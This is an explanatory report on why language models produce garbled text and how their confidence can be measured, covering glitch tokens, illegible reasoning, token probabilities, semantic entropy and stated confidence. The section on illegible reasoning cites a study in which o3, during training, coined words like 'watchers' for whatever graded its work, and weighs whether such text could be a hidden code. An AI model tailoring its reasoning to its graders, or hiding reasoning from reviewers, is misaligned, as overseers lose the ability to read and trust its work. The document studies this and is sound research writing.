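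Deleting the merge rules that create glitch tokens fixed 41% of these tokens in Qwen3.8-27B, but it broke so many ordinary tokens that the overall failure rate rose from 11.9% to 12.7%. "Infrastructure", for example, is an ordinary token that the tokenizer builds from the glitch token "rastructure". Without the rule that creates "rastructure", the word splits into three pieces, and the model fails the tests on it.

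There is less evidence on commercial models. Land and Bartolo found that OpenAI's models before GPT-4o mishandled many glitch tokens, and that GPT-4o, which has a new vocabulary, had new ones. Some strings that caused trouble for Claude 2.1 had no effect on the Claude 3 models.

Tang and colleagues list GPT-5, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5 as affected, but their references support this only for GPT-5. In a 2025 analysis, GPT-5 was asked to repeat an Abkhaz word for "population" and produced a Malayalam word that apparently means "people". The related meaning suggests that GPT-5 roughly captured the word's meaning but could not reproduce the word. The GPT-6 reference is a bug report about endless repetition, which can have other causes. The Claude Opus 5 reference concerns an ordinary phrase, not a rare token.

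### Illegible reasoning before a readable answer

Some reasoning models write gibberish in their chain of thought and then give a clear answer. Developers often train these models with reinforcement learning that rewards only a correct final answer, so the reasoning before it can take any form. Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, gave 14 models difficult science questions and had the legibility of their output scored. Ten were reasoning models: DeepSeek-R1, R1-Zero, QwQ, Qwen3 235B and six versions of Claude. All except the Claude models sometimes produced nonsensical phrases, random words or foreign characters. One chain of thought about a chemistry problem began clearly but later included the words "sending guilty ethan Benzyne".

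The reasoning usually became less legible as it went on, but the final answer was coherent. If a high temperature or a long context had made the model unable to write properly, the final answer should have suffered too. R1 was made from DeepSeek-V3 by reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-V3 almost never wrote illegibly, which suggests that the later training was responsible. The results for Claude show that reasoning models do not have to write this way. All 14 models are from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may differ.

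To test whether the illegible text was useful, Jose cut off QwQ's reasoning where it became illegible and made the model answer from the legible beginning alone. Accuracy fell by 53%. If this is a relative figure, a model that got 68% of questions right would get 32% right after the cut. The removed text clearly mattered, but the test doesn't show that the nonsense in it did, because the cut also removed any legible steps that came later and left the model with less reasoning overall. Removing only the nonsense would be a better test, although the model would then have to continue from a text unlike its own, which can itself reduce accuracy.

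In another test, QwQ answered each question 100 times. Among answers to the same question, the correlation between legibility and correctness averaged 0.06, close to zero. But reasoning was less legible on harder questions, even after a correction for length.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model answers 100 easy questions with 90% accuracy and 100 hard ones with 40% accuracy. Its reasoning is illegible for 10% of the easy questions and 50% of the hard ones, but within each group, the model is equally accurate whether or not its reasoning is legible.

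| | Legible reasoning | Illegible reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 81 of 90 right | 9 of 10 right |
| Hard questions | 20 of 50 right | 20 of 50 right |
| All questions | 101 of 140 right (72%) | 29 of 60 right (48%) |

Across all questions, answers with illegible reasoning are wrong more often, but only because illegible reasoning is more common on hard questions. A reader may be able to use it as a sign that a question was hard for the model, but not to decide which of several answers to that question to trust.

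### Shorthand, habit or drift

Illegible reasoning may be a private shorthand that the model has developed for solving problems. The loss of accuracy after the cut and the link with harder questions are consistent with this. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI's study of the reinforcement learning of its reasoning model o3, provides further support. During training, o3 used words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" more often, and increasingly used them to refer to whatever might be checking or grading its work. A reader who did not know this could mistake these words for noise. But OpenAI contrasts them with "disclaim", "illusions" and "overshadows", which it associates with degenerate reasoning, so a strange word is not necessarily part of a code.

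Jose considers a complex hidden code unlikely for two reasons. QwQ's illegible attempts were right no more often than its legible ones, which is evidence against illegible text being a superior form of reasoning. Claude also gets strong results with readable reasoning, so good performance does not require a code.

A second explanation is that the strange words are a habit left over from training. In GRPO, a common method of reinforcement learning, the model answers a question several times, and training compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If three of five answers are right, the average reward is 0.6, so a right answer gets a credit of +0.4 and a wrong one −0.6, before scaling. Every token in an answer gets the same credit, so a useless word in a right answer becomes more likely, just as the calculation next to it does. The word may have been useful earlier in training,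 or it may have appeared in successful answers by chance. This would explain why illegible attempts do no better than legible ones.

The third explanation doesn't assume that the gibberish is useful. If a useless word is equally common in right and wrong answers, the credits and penalties for it cancel out on average, so training makes the model neither more nor less likely to use it. The model's language can then drift because the reward doesn't correct it.

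*Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility*, a fall 2025 project from the research program SPAR, deliberately produced similar gibberish. The researchers trained two small models derived from DeepSeek-R1 on mathematics problems and raised the temperature at which the models wrote their practice answers. At a temperature of 1.5, with an extra reward for entropy, several runs produced more and more nonsense tokens while accuracy stayed the same or improved. At 1.3, or without the extra reward, the runs produced little or no nonsense.

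One problem was to calculate how many weeks someone earning $80 a week must work to buy an $800 phone after trading in an old one for $240. The model's reasoning was full of programming terms and characters from several scripts, but in between it correctly calculated $800 − $240 = $560 and $560 / $80 = 7. The researchers conclude that the model had learned to ignore the nonsense, and they found hardly any case where a nonsense token seemed to contribute to the reasoning.

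In a longer run on other problems, a model trained at a temperature of T = 1.5 still wrote some nonsense when the researchers sampled from it at T = 1, but it answered correctly. Training had made the odd tokens more likely, so they no longer came only from the flattening of the distribution at high temperature. Some of them, such as "Schedulers" and "Illuminate", appeared in several independent runs, so the drift was not completely random.

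The researchers also tried to force a shorthand by rewarding answers that stayed within a token limit. In one run, the limit tightened over time and the model's answers shrank to about 180 tokens. Accuracy fell from a peak of 80% to 47%, but the reasoning stayed mostly legible. With even tighter limits, the models largely stopped calculating and guessed.

These experiments show that drift alone can produce gibberish in a model that still answers correctly. They are weaker evidence about R1 or QwQ, since the models were small, the training temperature was unrealistically high, and the nonsense also spread into the final answers. The researchers did not measure the effect of removing the nonsense. One reader of the project expects that models that already produce gibberish will eventually learn to make some use of it, because occasional use would earn more reward than none. Longer training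 runs with larger models could test this.

The three explanations can all be true of different words in the same chain of thought. So far, habit and drift explain more of the evidence than an efficient code does, but the cut-off experiment does not show how much of the illegible text is useful. Under any of the three, the gibberish is better evidence of how developers trained the model than of how sure the model is of its answer.

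### Inputs that lead a chatbot off course

Some inputs are so unlike ordinary requests that a chatbot stops responding the way a chatbot normally does. When told to repeat a word endlessly, some models have done so for a while and then switched to unrelated text. Researchers have found that this text can include passages memorized from the training data. A model typically gives high probabilities to a passage it has memorized, even if the passage looks random to a reader. Such text reveals some of what the training data contained, but it doesn't show whether the model can answer a normal question.

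Developers and outside testers now check models for this behavior. AVID (2026), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, reports that gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, passed 254 of 256 attempts in a test with repeated strings. This was one automated test of a fairly small model, so it doesn't show how common the problem is in the most widely used chatbots.

Some inputs have a milder effect. *Opus 5 Glitch Text* (2026), a forum post, describes a short, ordinary phrase that made Claude Opus 5 write what looked like another user's message, which was mostly fluent and so not gibberish in the usual sense. The post's author first suspected a leak of other people's conversations, but came to think that the model was continuing the prompt, as a base model would. Other users could reproduce this only with certain settings or accounts, and some later reported that it had stopped working on Claude's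 website. If the author's explanation is right, a chatbot can still revert to continuing a document after post-training.

### Signs that help tell the causes apart

A single reply is rarely enough to identify the cause of broken text. Repeating the request under slightly different conditions can help, as can token probabilities if the programmer has access to them. Tokens that appear only because of a high temperature have low probabilities at T = 1, whereas Anthropic's first token fault gave the stray tokens high probabilities. The signs below follow from the cases in this section and from how sampling works. They are not a tested diagnostic method, and two causes can occur together.

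| Cause | What the text looks like | What happens on a second try | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-temperature sampling | Odd tokens of many kinds, often more of them as the text goes on | Different nonsense in different places | Whether the nonsense disappears at a lower temperature |
| Serving fault | Stray foreign words, syntax errors or word salad at a normal temperature, sometimes followed by normal text | The same prompt may work | Whether other users report problems at the same time |
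| Glitch token | The model misreads, misspells or replaces one particular string | The same string usually causes trouble again, even at T = 0 | Whether a space or a different spelling solves the problem |
| Training that rewards only the final answer | Strange words in the chain of thought, usually towards its end, and then a readable answer | Often similar, particularly on hard questions | Whether the final answer is coherent |
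| Unusual input | Unrelated but often fluent text, for example after many repetitions of a word | Depends on the exact wording and settings | Whether a normally worded request gets a normal answer |

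## What token probabilities and repeated answers say about correctness

A chatbot user sees only one finished answer, but a programmer can often also get the probabilities of the tokens in that answer and the model's answers when it is asked the same question again. Either can be used to estimate the model's confidence without asking it how sure it is. Both methods work reasonably well for some questions, but they fail on errors that the model makes with high probability every time.

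### A single answer token

Token probabilities are easiest to interpret when a claim has only one wording, such as a single letter in a multiple-choice test.

In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found in *Language models (mostly) know what they know* that larger models were well calibrated on many kinds of multiple-choice and true-or-false questions when the questions were formatted properly. Replacing one option with "none of the above" made the models less accurate and less well calibrated.

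The researchers also found a way to measure confidence on an open question with a single token. They have the model propose an answer, then ask it whether that answer is true or false. The probability of the token "True", called P(True), is the confidence. P(True) gave encouraging results on a range of tasks, and it improved when the prompt also included several other answers the model had sampled.

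OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found that the base version of GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice tests, but that post-training made its calibration worse. Calibration Ledger's *GPT-4 (OpenAI)*, an entry in a collection of published calibration results, notes that developers of leading models rarely report such a finding.

Post-training can harm calibration without making the model less accurate. Suppose a base model assigns two options probabilities of 70% and 30%, and the more probable option is right 70% of the time. If post-training doubles every logit, the probabilities become 84% and 16%. The more probable option is the same and is still right 70% of the time, so the model is now overconfident by 14 points. A temperature of 2 would restore the original probabilities. Kadavath and colleagues found that adjusting the temperature could repair the calibration of a model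 trained on human feedback, but this works only if post-training sharpened the probabilities fairly evenly.

Multiple-choice tests also limit how well any confidence figure can do, because some right answers are lucky guesses. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, calculates this limit. Let a be the model's accuracy and c the accuracy of pure guessing, which is 25% with four options. If the model either knows an answer or guesses evenly, it knows a share

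K = (a − c) / (1 − c)

of the answers, and the highest possible AUROC is

K / a + ½ × (1 − K) × c / a

The first term covers right answers that the model gives without guessing, which can all rank above the wrong ones. The second covers lucky guesses, which can't be told apart from unlucky ones and so rank above them only half the time. Gemma 3 12B got 38.6% of a set of graduate-level science questions right. By this calculation, it answered 18% of the questions without guessing, more than half of its right answers were luck, and no confidence measure could have had an AUROC above 0.735. The agreement between its repeated answers had an AUROC of 0.605, which is weak, but less weak when compared with 0.735 than with 1.

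### When the model reasons before it answers

In a reasoning model, the probability of the final letter depends on the chain of thought before it. Suppose half of a model's chains conclude that the answer is B and the other half that it is C. The final letter repeats the chain's conclusion, so it may have a probability of 99.9% each time, even though the model chooses B only half the time.

Real models come close to this. Althoubi cites a 2026 study by Utkarsh Bahuguna of small models on hard science questions. The models were as confident in answers that disagreed with the majority as in answers that agreed. The answers that disagreed had a median margin of 20.52 in log-probability, a ratio of about 800 million to one. Althoubi also cites a study by Tairan Fu and colleagues, which found that reasoning raises a model's confidence more when its answer is wrong than when it is right.

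Althoubi's own experiment separates the effect of reasoning from other differences between models by using Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 32B, open models that can answer with or without a chain of thought using the same weights. Althoubi had these two models and four others answer 1,171 problems eight times each, then fitted a formula that predicts correctness from six signals. For Qwen3 8B, the coefficient for the answer's log-probability was positive without reasoning (+0.129) and negative with it (−0.176). Althoubi concludes that with reasoning, a more confident answer token points to a wrong answer. This may go too far, because each coefficient also depends on the other five signals, and Qwen3 32B had a negative coefficient in both modes. But the signal is clearly unstable, since the AUROC of the answer tokens' entropy ranged from 0.389 to 0.803 within a single model, depending on the test.

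Averaging over several chains gives a better estimate. In *From Model Choice to Model Belief*, Sun and Zhang (2025) compare counting how often the model picks each option with averaging the option's probability at the token where the choice becomes clear. They prove that both methods converge to the same result as the number of chains grows, if the decoder samples at T = 1 without truncation.

Reading an option's probability usually takes fewer runs than counting how often the model chooses it. If the model writes nothing before its answer and an option has a probability of 60%, a single reading gives exactly 60%. Counting has a standard error of about 15 percentage points after ten runs and about 5 after 100. When Sun and Zhang had a model simulate shoppers who respond to prices, reading the probabilities took about a twentieth of the computation that counting did.

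Much of this advantage disappears in a reasoning model. Once the chain of thought has settled the answer, each reading is close to 0% or 100% and shows little more than which option the model chose. The proof also covers only what the model would choose, and an option it would pick in 95% of runs can still be wrong.

### Averages that hide a wrong token

For a free-text answer, the programmer has to combine many token probabilities. In the earlier sentence with a guessed birthday, one token had a probability of 0.10 and the other nine had 0.99, which gave a product of 0.09 and a geometric mean of 0.79. Both figures become less useful in longer answers.

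| Length in tokens | Mean, all at 0.99 | Mean, one at 0.10 | Product, all at 0.99 | Product, one at 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.990 | 0.787 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 0.968 | 0.37 | 0.04 |
| 1,000 | 0.990 | 0.988 | 0.00004 | 0.000004 |

In a 1,000-token answer, the doubtful date lowers the mean by only 0.002. It cuts the product to about a tenth, but the product is already so small for any long answer that the drop is hard to notice. The lowest single probability would be 0.10 at any length, but it would also flag unusual names and harmless words that were unexpected.

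Researchers usually average token probabilities using perplexity, the inverse of their geometric mean. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves that perplexity can fail to show whether a model is right, even when the task is just to copy a string of zeros and ones. The proof covers most models built on the Transformer, the standard network design for language models. If such a model can confidently copy one string that is long enough, there must be another string that it copies wrongly, even though its perplexity on the correct copy is almost as low as on the first.

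The proof starts with a string that the model copies well, such as 1,000 zeros, and changes one digit. A single digit in a long input has very little influence on the network's output, so the model still writes a zero there and gets the copy wrong. Suppose the model gives each correct zero a probability of 0.999 and the changed digit only 0.001. The geometric mean of these probabilities is still 0.992, because the low probability is only one of 1,000 terms.

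The researchers also tested Gemma 3 4B on strings of 0s and on the same strings ending in a 1. As the strings grew longer, the probability of the final 1 fell sharply, while the perplexities of the two kinds of string converged. The results were noisy, partly because the model sometimes predicted the end of the line too early.

Perplexity has another weakness that does not depend on length. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions with accuracy a and always has the same confidence p in its answer. Its average log-perplexity on the correct answers is

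L = − a × log p − (1 − a) × log(1 − p)

where lower is better. A model with 70% accuracy and 70% confidence has L = 0.61. A model with 80% accuracy and 99% confidence has L = 0.93, so perplexity favors the less accurate model. At 99% confidence, a model would need an accuracy of 87% to draw level.

Veličković and colleagues saved copies of a small network every 100 training steps as it learned to tell whether a string contains an odd number of ones. On strings of up to 16 digits, the length it had trained on, lower perplexity went with higher accuracy (a correlation of −0.94). On strings of 128 digits, the correlation was positive, and the most accurate copy had one of the worst perplexities. The paper is mainly about choosing between models, and its tasks are far from ordinary chatbot use, but it shows that low perplexity doesn't guarantee correctness, particularly for long or unfamiliar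 inputs.

### Grouping answers by meaning

Averaging also does nothing about the earlier problem that the many wordings of one fact share its probability. Semantic entropy, which Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues presented in *Nature* in 2024, counts meanings instead of wordings. The procedure has three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question at a temperature above 0.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other. A separate language model can judge this.
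3. Calculate the entropy over the groups, where p_c is the share of answers in group c:

H = − sum_c p_c ln p_c

Suppose that six of ten answers name Canberra, three name Sydney and one names Melbourne. The semantic entropy is

H = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90

H is in nats because the logarithm is natural (1 nat is 1.44 bits). It would be 0 if all ten answers meant the same thing and 2.30 if they all differed in meaning. If the six Canberra answers came in four wordings, used twice, twice, once and once, the entropy over wordings would be 1.70, so almost half of the apparent uncertainty would come from differences in phrasing.

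A simpler measure is the share of answers in the largest group, here 60%. This share would stay the same if the other four answers named four different cities, whereas the entropy would rise from 0.90 to 1.23. Both measures depend on grouping the answers correctly. "Canberra, which replaced Melbourne in 1927" implies "Canberra", but not the reverse, so a strict judge that requires each answer to imply the other would count them as different.

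### False answers that never change

If a model gives the same false answer every time, the semantic entropy is 0, just as it is when the model always gives the correct answer. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens. They collected four open models' greedy answers to trivia and science questions, then sampled 15 more answers to each question that a model got wrong. They counted an error as self-consistent if all 16 answers meant the same.

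They then tested how well several methods could tell right answers from errors of each type. The table gives the range of AUROC over the four models and two sets of questions.

| Method | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities of the answer | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal state | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
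| The same, with a second model's internal state | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

Semantic entropy was the best of the three methods that need no training when errors varied, and generally the worst when they did not. The low scores follow almost directly from the definition. Self-consistent errors have an entropy of 0, so a right answer can tie with them but never rank higher, which limits the AUROC to 0.5. (The few values slightly above 0.5 suggest that the two calculations differed in some detail.)

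The frequency of such errors therefore matters more than the AUROC. Among nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer varying errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. If this trend continues, repeated sampling will miss a growing share of the remaining errors.

Asking a different model may help catch self-consistent errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error. This is probably why adding a second model's internal state improved the trained classifier. The 9.6% figure comes from one pair of models, though, and models with more similar training data could share more errors.

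### What temperature does to agreement

Agreement also depends on the temperature. With the invented logits for the capital of Australia, where "Canberra" is one point higher than "Sydney", the chances are as follows.

| Temperature | Two samples name the same city or word | All of ten samples are "Canberra" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 79% | 28% |
| 1 | 55% | 3% |
| 2 | 36% | 0.1% |

Greedy decoding (a temperature of 0) would give the same answer ten times, apart from small numerical variations, so agreement between those answers is not evidence that they are correct. Very high temperatures also make agreement a poor measure, because they add disagreement unrelated to the question and can turn the answers into gibberish.

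Low temperatures can also make an unstable error look stable. If the logits of "Canberra" and "Sydney" were swapped, all 15 samples would be "Sydney" 14% of the time at T = 0.5 but 0.4% of the time at T = 1. Tan and colleagues sampled at T = 0.5, so some of the errors they counted as self-consistent would probably have varied at T = 1.

Veličković and colleagues give the conversion for two options. If an option has a probability of p at T = 1, the decoder draws it with probability

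p^(1/T) / (p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T))

An option with 90% probability at temperature T = 1 comes up 97.5% of the time at T = 0.6, a setting used in several of these studies, and 75% of the time at T = 2. A rule such as "trust answers with at least 90% agreement" is therefore meaningful only at the temperature where it was tested.

### Reasoning makes wrong answers more alike

People who sample several answers often also use them to choose a final one. This technique, called self-consistency, picks the most common answer. It works best when the wrong answers differ from one another, because a wrong answer is then rarely more common than the right one.

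Althoubi measured how scattered they are. If a model gives n wrong answers to a problem, and n_a of them are the particular answer a, the chance that two randomly chosen wrong answers match is

C = sum_a n_a × (n_a − 1) / (n × (n − 1))

If five wrong answers split three to two, C = (6 + 2) / 20 = 0.4. The table shows the average C for Qwen3 with reasoning on and off.

| Test | 8B, on | 8B, off | 32B, on | 32B, off |
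|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| AIME (mathematics contest) | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| AMC (mathematics contest) | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| GPQA Diamond (science, 4 options) | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| MMLU-Pro (mixed subjects, 10 options) | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.59 |

In all ten comparisons, wrong answers matched each other more often when the model reasoned. Because the model made fewer errors when it reasoned, it had failed on different problems with and without reasoning. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison using only problems on which the model gave at least two wrong answers in each mode. One pair had too few such problems, and the other nine showed the same effect.

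Voting was still useful despite this. Reasoning also reduced the share of problems on which fewer than half the answers were right, from 37% to 14% on average. On MATH-500, majority voting corrected about a quarter of the remaining errors, whether or not the models reasoned. Agreement also remained a good signal of correctness. For Qwen3 8B, its AUROC on MATH-500 was 0.92 with reasoning and 0.95 without, and on the other tests it was 0.81 with reasoning and 0.87 without.

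Giving more weight to confident answers was not significantly better than a plain majority vote in any of the 280 combinations Althoubi tried: seven weighting methods, eight models (counting each Qwen3 mode as a model) and five tests. The weighted and plain votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time, so weighting could make little difference.

Multiple-choice questions need extra care because a model may keep choosing an option because of its position in the list. In a 2026 study by Kaihua Ding that Althoubi describes, shuffling the options lowered the accuracy of the majority answer from 50% to 29%. GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of the GPQA questions for which more than 80% of its answers agreed. The 48% figure is only a rough guide, since the data came from students' separate runs with no record of the exact model version. Changing the order of the options between samples is still advisable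 when using agreement on such questions.

### Uncertainty during the reasoning

A chain of thought contains hundreds or thousands of token probabilities, which may show that the reasoning is going wrong before the answer appears. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) found higher average entropy in invalid segments of reasoning than in valid ones. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (ICML 2026) predicted whether answers were correct from how uncertainty changed over the whole chain, for example whether it rose or fell. Its predictions had an AUROC of up to 0.807 for five models on two reasoning tests.

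Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Fail*, argue that failures develop in two ways. In a committed failure, the model settles on a wrong path early, so the first part of its reasoning chain best predicts the failure, and adding later tokens weakens the prediction. In persistent uncertainty, the model never settles on a path, and each additional part of the chain improves the prediction.

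They tested this on 23 combinations of models and question sets. For each, they calculated entropy, the top token's lead and similar quantities over the first 128 to 2,048 tokens, and trained a simple classifier on these quantities to predict wrong answers. They then checked whether any early part of the chain predicted failure better than the whole chain did. They classed the 14 combinations where it did as committed and the other nine as persistent.

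The theory's predictions held in 20 of the 23 cases: all 14 committed ones and six of the nine persistent ones, with the other three close to the boundary. This agreement is partly circular, because the researchers classed a combination as committed when an early part of the chain beat the whole chain, which is also what the theory predicts for it. In most of the 14, the confidence interval for the difference between the early part and the whole chain included zero, and the pooled difference was only 0.013 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The pattern depends on the task as well as the model. GPT-4o showed persistent uncertainty on MATH-500 and a weak sign of commitment on GPQA.

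The paper's comparison with repeated answers may be more useful in practice. Three models each answered the GPQA questions 15 times. PR-AUC measures how well a score picks out the failures (1 is perfect, and random scores give a value equal to the failure rate). Agreement between the answers reached a PR-AUC of about 0.78, compared with about 0.42 for the token signals from one answer. Combining the two added 0.026 to 0.045, but the confidence intervals included zero.

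Agreement between repeated answers was better even for Gemma 4 31B, which was in the committed group on these questions. In theory, a committed model should repeat its error, so agreement should not reveal it. The result suggests that a model can commit early to a wrong path in one answer and take another path in the next.

### The length of the reasoning

Reasoning models tend to write more when they get a question wrong. In *U-Space* (October 2026), the median reasoning chain on four tests was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long for wrong answers as for right ones, but the lengths for right and wrong answers overlapped substantially.

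Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025), in *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, tested whether the length of a model's reasoning trace alone can serve as a measure of confidence. They used six reasoning models, all derived from Qwen2.5, and ten sets of questions. On average, length was about as good a measure as the confidence the models stated when asked. The table compares the AUROC values of length and other signals for OpenThinker2 32B.

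| Signal | Average of ten sets | TriviaQA (trivia) | SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the chain | 0.728 | 0.810 | 0.616 |
| Count of the 50 tokens with the highest average entropy | 0.738 | 0.808 | 0.628 |
| Count of the best single token | 0.724 | 0.814 | 0.619 |
| Probability of the whole output | 0.744 | 0.844 | 0.625 |

The best single token was usually "maybe". The researchers picked it for each set after seeing the results, so the third row somewhat overstates how well a single token works. Still, counting one word did almost as well as using the full set of probabilities.

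The researchers call words such as "maybe" and "wait" forking tokens, because the model's probabilities are spread out at these points and the text could continue in very different ways. Longer chains contain more of them, which may be why length helps predict whether an answer is correct. Difficulty is only part of the explanation, since length still predicted correctness better than chance among questions of similar difficulty. Another possible cause is that GRPO, the training method described earlier, divides the penalty for a wrong answer by the answer's length, so each token in a long wrong answer receives a smaller penalty. Training with a version of GRPO that doesn't do this had a similar effect, although both effects were small. The average AUROC of length rose from 0.558 to 0.585 with ordinary GRPO and to 0.591 with the modified version.

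Devic and colleagues conclude that length becomes informative only through reasoning training. Althoubi disagrees, because length was equally informative on MATH-500 in models with and without reasoning (average AUROC about 0.87 for both), and the best result came from Gemma 3 27B, which has no reasoning training. The type of question probably explains the disagreement, since Devic and colleagues mostly used questions with short answers. In Althoubi's tests, AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.97 on open mathematics problems, where solutions vary greatly in length, but only from 0.52 to 0.80 on multiple-choice questions.

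Althoubi's data also suggest that counting hedging words is mainly an indirect way of measuring length. For Qwen3 8B on MATH-500, the count's AUROC fell from 0.807 to 0.474 after a correction for length. Length was also the signal that transferred worst to other tests. In all eight models, its AUROC was 0.08 to 0.22 lower on those tests than on MATH-500. A long chain is therefore a reason to check an answer, but a length cutoff that works for one model and type of question may fail for another.

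### Which models give access

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read every token probability and set any temperature. Thoria and colleagues retrieved the 200 most probable tokens at each step, which together held about 99% of the total probability. Companies that offer their models only through an interface decide what programmers can see and change, and these limits differ even between models from the same company.

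| Model | Log-probabilities | Temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models on one's own hardware | All tokens | Free choice |
| GPT-4o | The 20 most probable tokens | Adjustable |
| GPT-5.4 | Only with reasoning effort set to "none" | Only with reasoning effort set to "none" |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | The 20 most probable tokens | Adjustable |
| Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | None | Default only |

The entries for GPT-5.4 and for Claude's temperature come from the developers' documentation mentioned earlier. The other entries for commercial models show what Thoria and colleagues found at the time of their tests, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro are no longer recent. *SELFDOUBT*, a paper at ICML 2026, says that the interfaces of proprietary reasoning models generally provide neither logits nor the probabilities of the reasoning tokens.

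The probabilities of the top twenty tokens are enough to measure confidence in a multiple-choice letter, but calculating exact entropy requires the full distribution. Repeated answers need no special access. A programmer can collect them from any model, even at a fixed default temperature, and a user can do the same by asking in several new chats. However, this takes more computation, because semantic entropy typically requires five to ten answers per question, and a reasoning model writes a new chain of thought for each.

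## What happens when a model is asked how sure it is

Asking a model for its confidence takes less computation than comparing repeated answers, because it only adds a line to the prompt, such as "Give your answer and the probability that it is correct, from 0 to 100." This works with any chatbot, even if its developer hides the token probabilities. Most models reply with a high number, which on hard questions is usually far above their accuracy.

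### How the number comes about

The decoder picks the confidence number the same way it picks the rest of the reply. Suppose that after "Canberra. Confidence:", the model assigns a probability of 55% to "95", 25% to "90", 15% to "100" and 5% to "80". At T = 1, a user who repeats the question will see "95" in about 55% of the replies and another number in the rest. Greedy decoding always gives "95". Each of the four probabilities is the chance that the model writes that number, not the chance that Canberra is the capital.

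The number can still be informative, because the network computes it from a context that contains the question and the answer. But small choices in the prompt also affect it. If the model has to give the number before the answer, the number can only refer to the question in general. A scale of whole numbers from 0 to 10 can't express 95%. Some vocabularies split "95" into digits instead of giving it a single token, so once the model has sampled "9", the only possible numbers are 9 and 90 to 99.

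Assigning a model an identity can also change how confident it says it is. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues told Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o to answer as an expert, a layperson, or people of different races, genders and ages. The models' stated confidence followed stereotypes about these groups.

### Early results

In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022), Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans trained GPT-3 to state its confidence in its answers to arithmetic problems. Each training example contained a problem, GPT-3's own answer, and a confidence equal to GPT-3's accuracy on problems of that type. If it got 40% of a certain kind of subtraction right, the target for every such problem was 40%. After training on addition and subtraction, its stated confidence remained moderately calibrated on multiplication,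 division and questions with several correct answers. A model can therefore learn to state a meaningful confidence, but GPT-3 needed special training to do so, and all the tasks were arithmetic.

In *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023), Katherine Tian and colleagues tried the same with chatbots that had no such training, including ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude. The questions covered trivia, science and common misconceptions. The stated numbers were typically better calibrated than the probabilities the models assigned to their answers, and often cut the expected calibration error by about half. The stated numbers did better partly because post-training had made the probabilities unreliable. Cacioli (2026) notes in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* that the stated numbers were still systematically too high under simple prompts.

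Miao Xiong and colleagues got a less favorable result in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023). They tested five models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2 Chat, on commonsense questions, arithmetic and other tasks. The models mostly stated confidence levels between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five. More capable models did better, but still not well. Methods that use token probabilities were only slightly better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In one case their AUROC was 0.605 compared with 0.522, and both values are close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

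The two studies are compatible. A model that states 90% confidence in every answer is almost calibrated on trivia questions if it gets 85% of them right, but 40 points overconfident on arithmetic if it gets half the problems right. Its stated confidence doesn't help a user find the errors in either case.

### Current models on very hard questions

More recent figures come from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a test of 2,500 expert-level questions. Each model gives a final answer and an estimate of its confidence. According to Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, the results page of one of the test's two organizers, the calibration error is a root mean square, which gives more weight to large gaps than ECE does:

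error = sqrt( sum_m (|B_m| / N) × (accuracy(B_m) − confidence(B_m))² )

The table combines Scale's results from two 2026 copies of the Wikipedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*. The last column, calculated for comparison, shows the error a model with the same accuracy would have if it stated 100% confidence in every answer.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if it always stated 100% |
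|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51 | 54 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38 | 56 |
| Muse Spark | 40.6% | 50 | 59 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47 | 64 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4% | 46 | 66 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67 | 76 |
| GLM 4.5 | 8.3% | 79 | 92 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.7% | 83 | 94 |
| Nova Pro | 4.4% | 80 | 96 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did barely better than a model that is always certain. But errors this large are avoidable, because another model in the September 2026 table had an accuracy of 46.5% and an error of only 20, the lowest listed.

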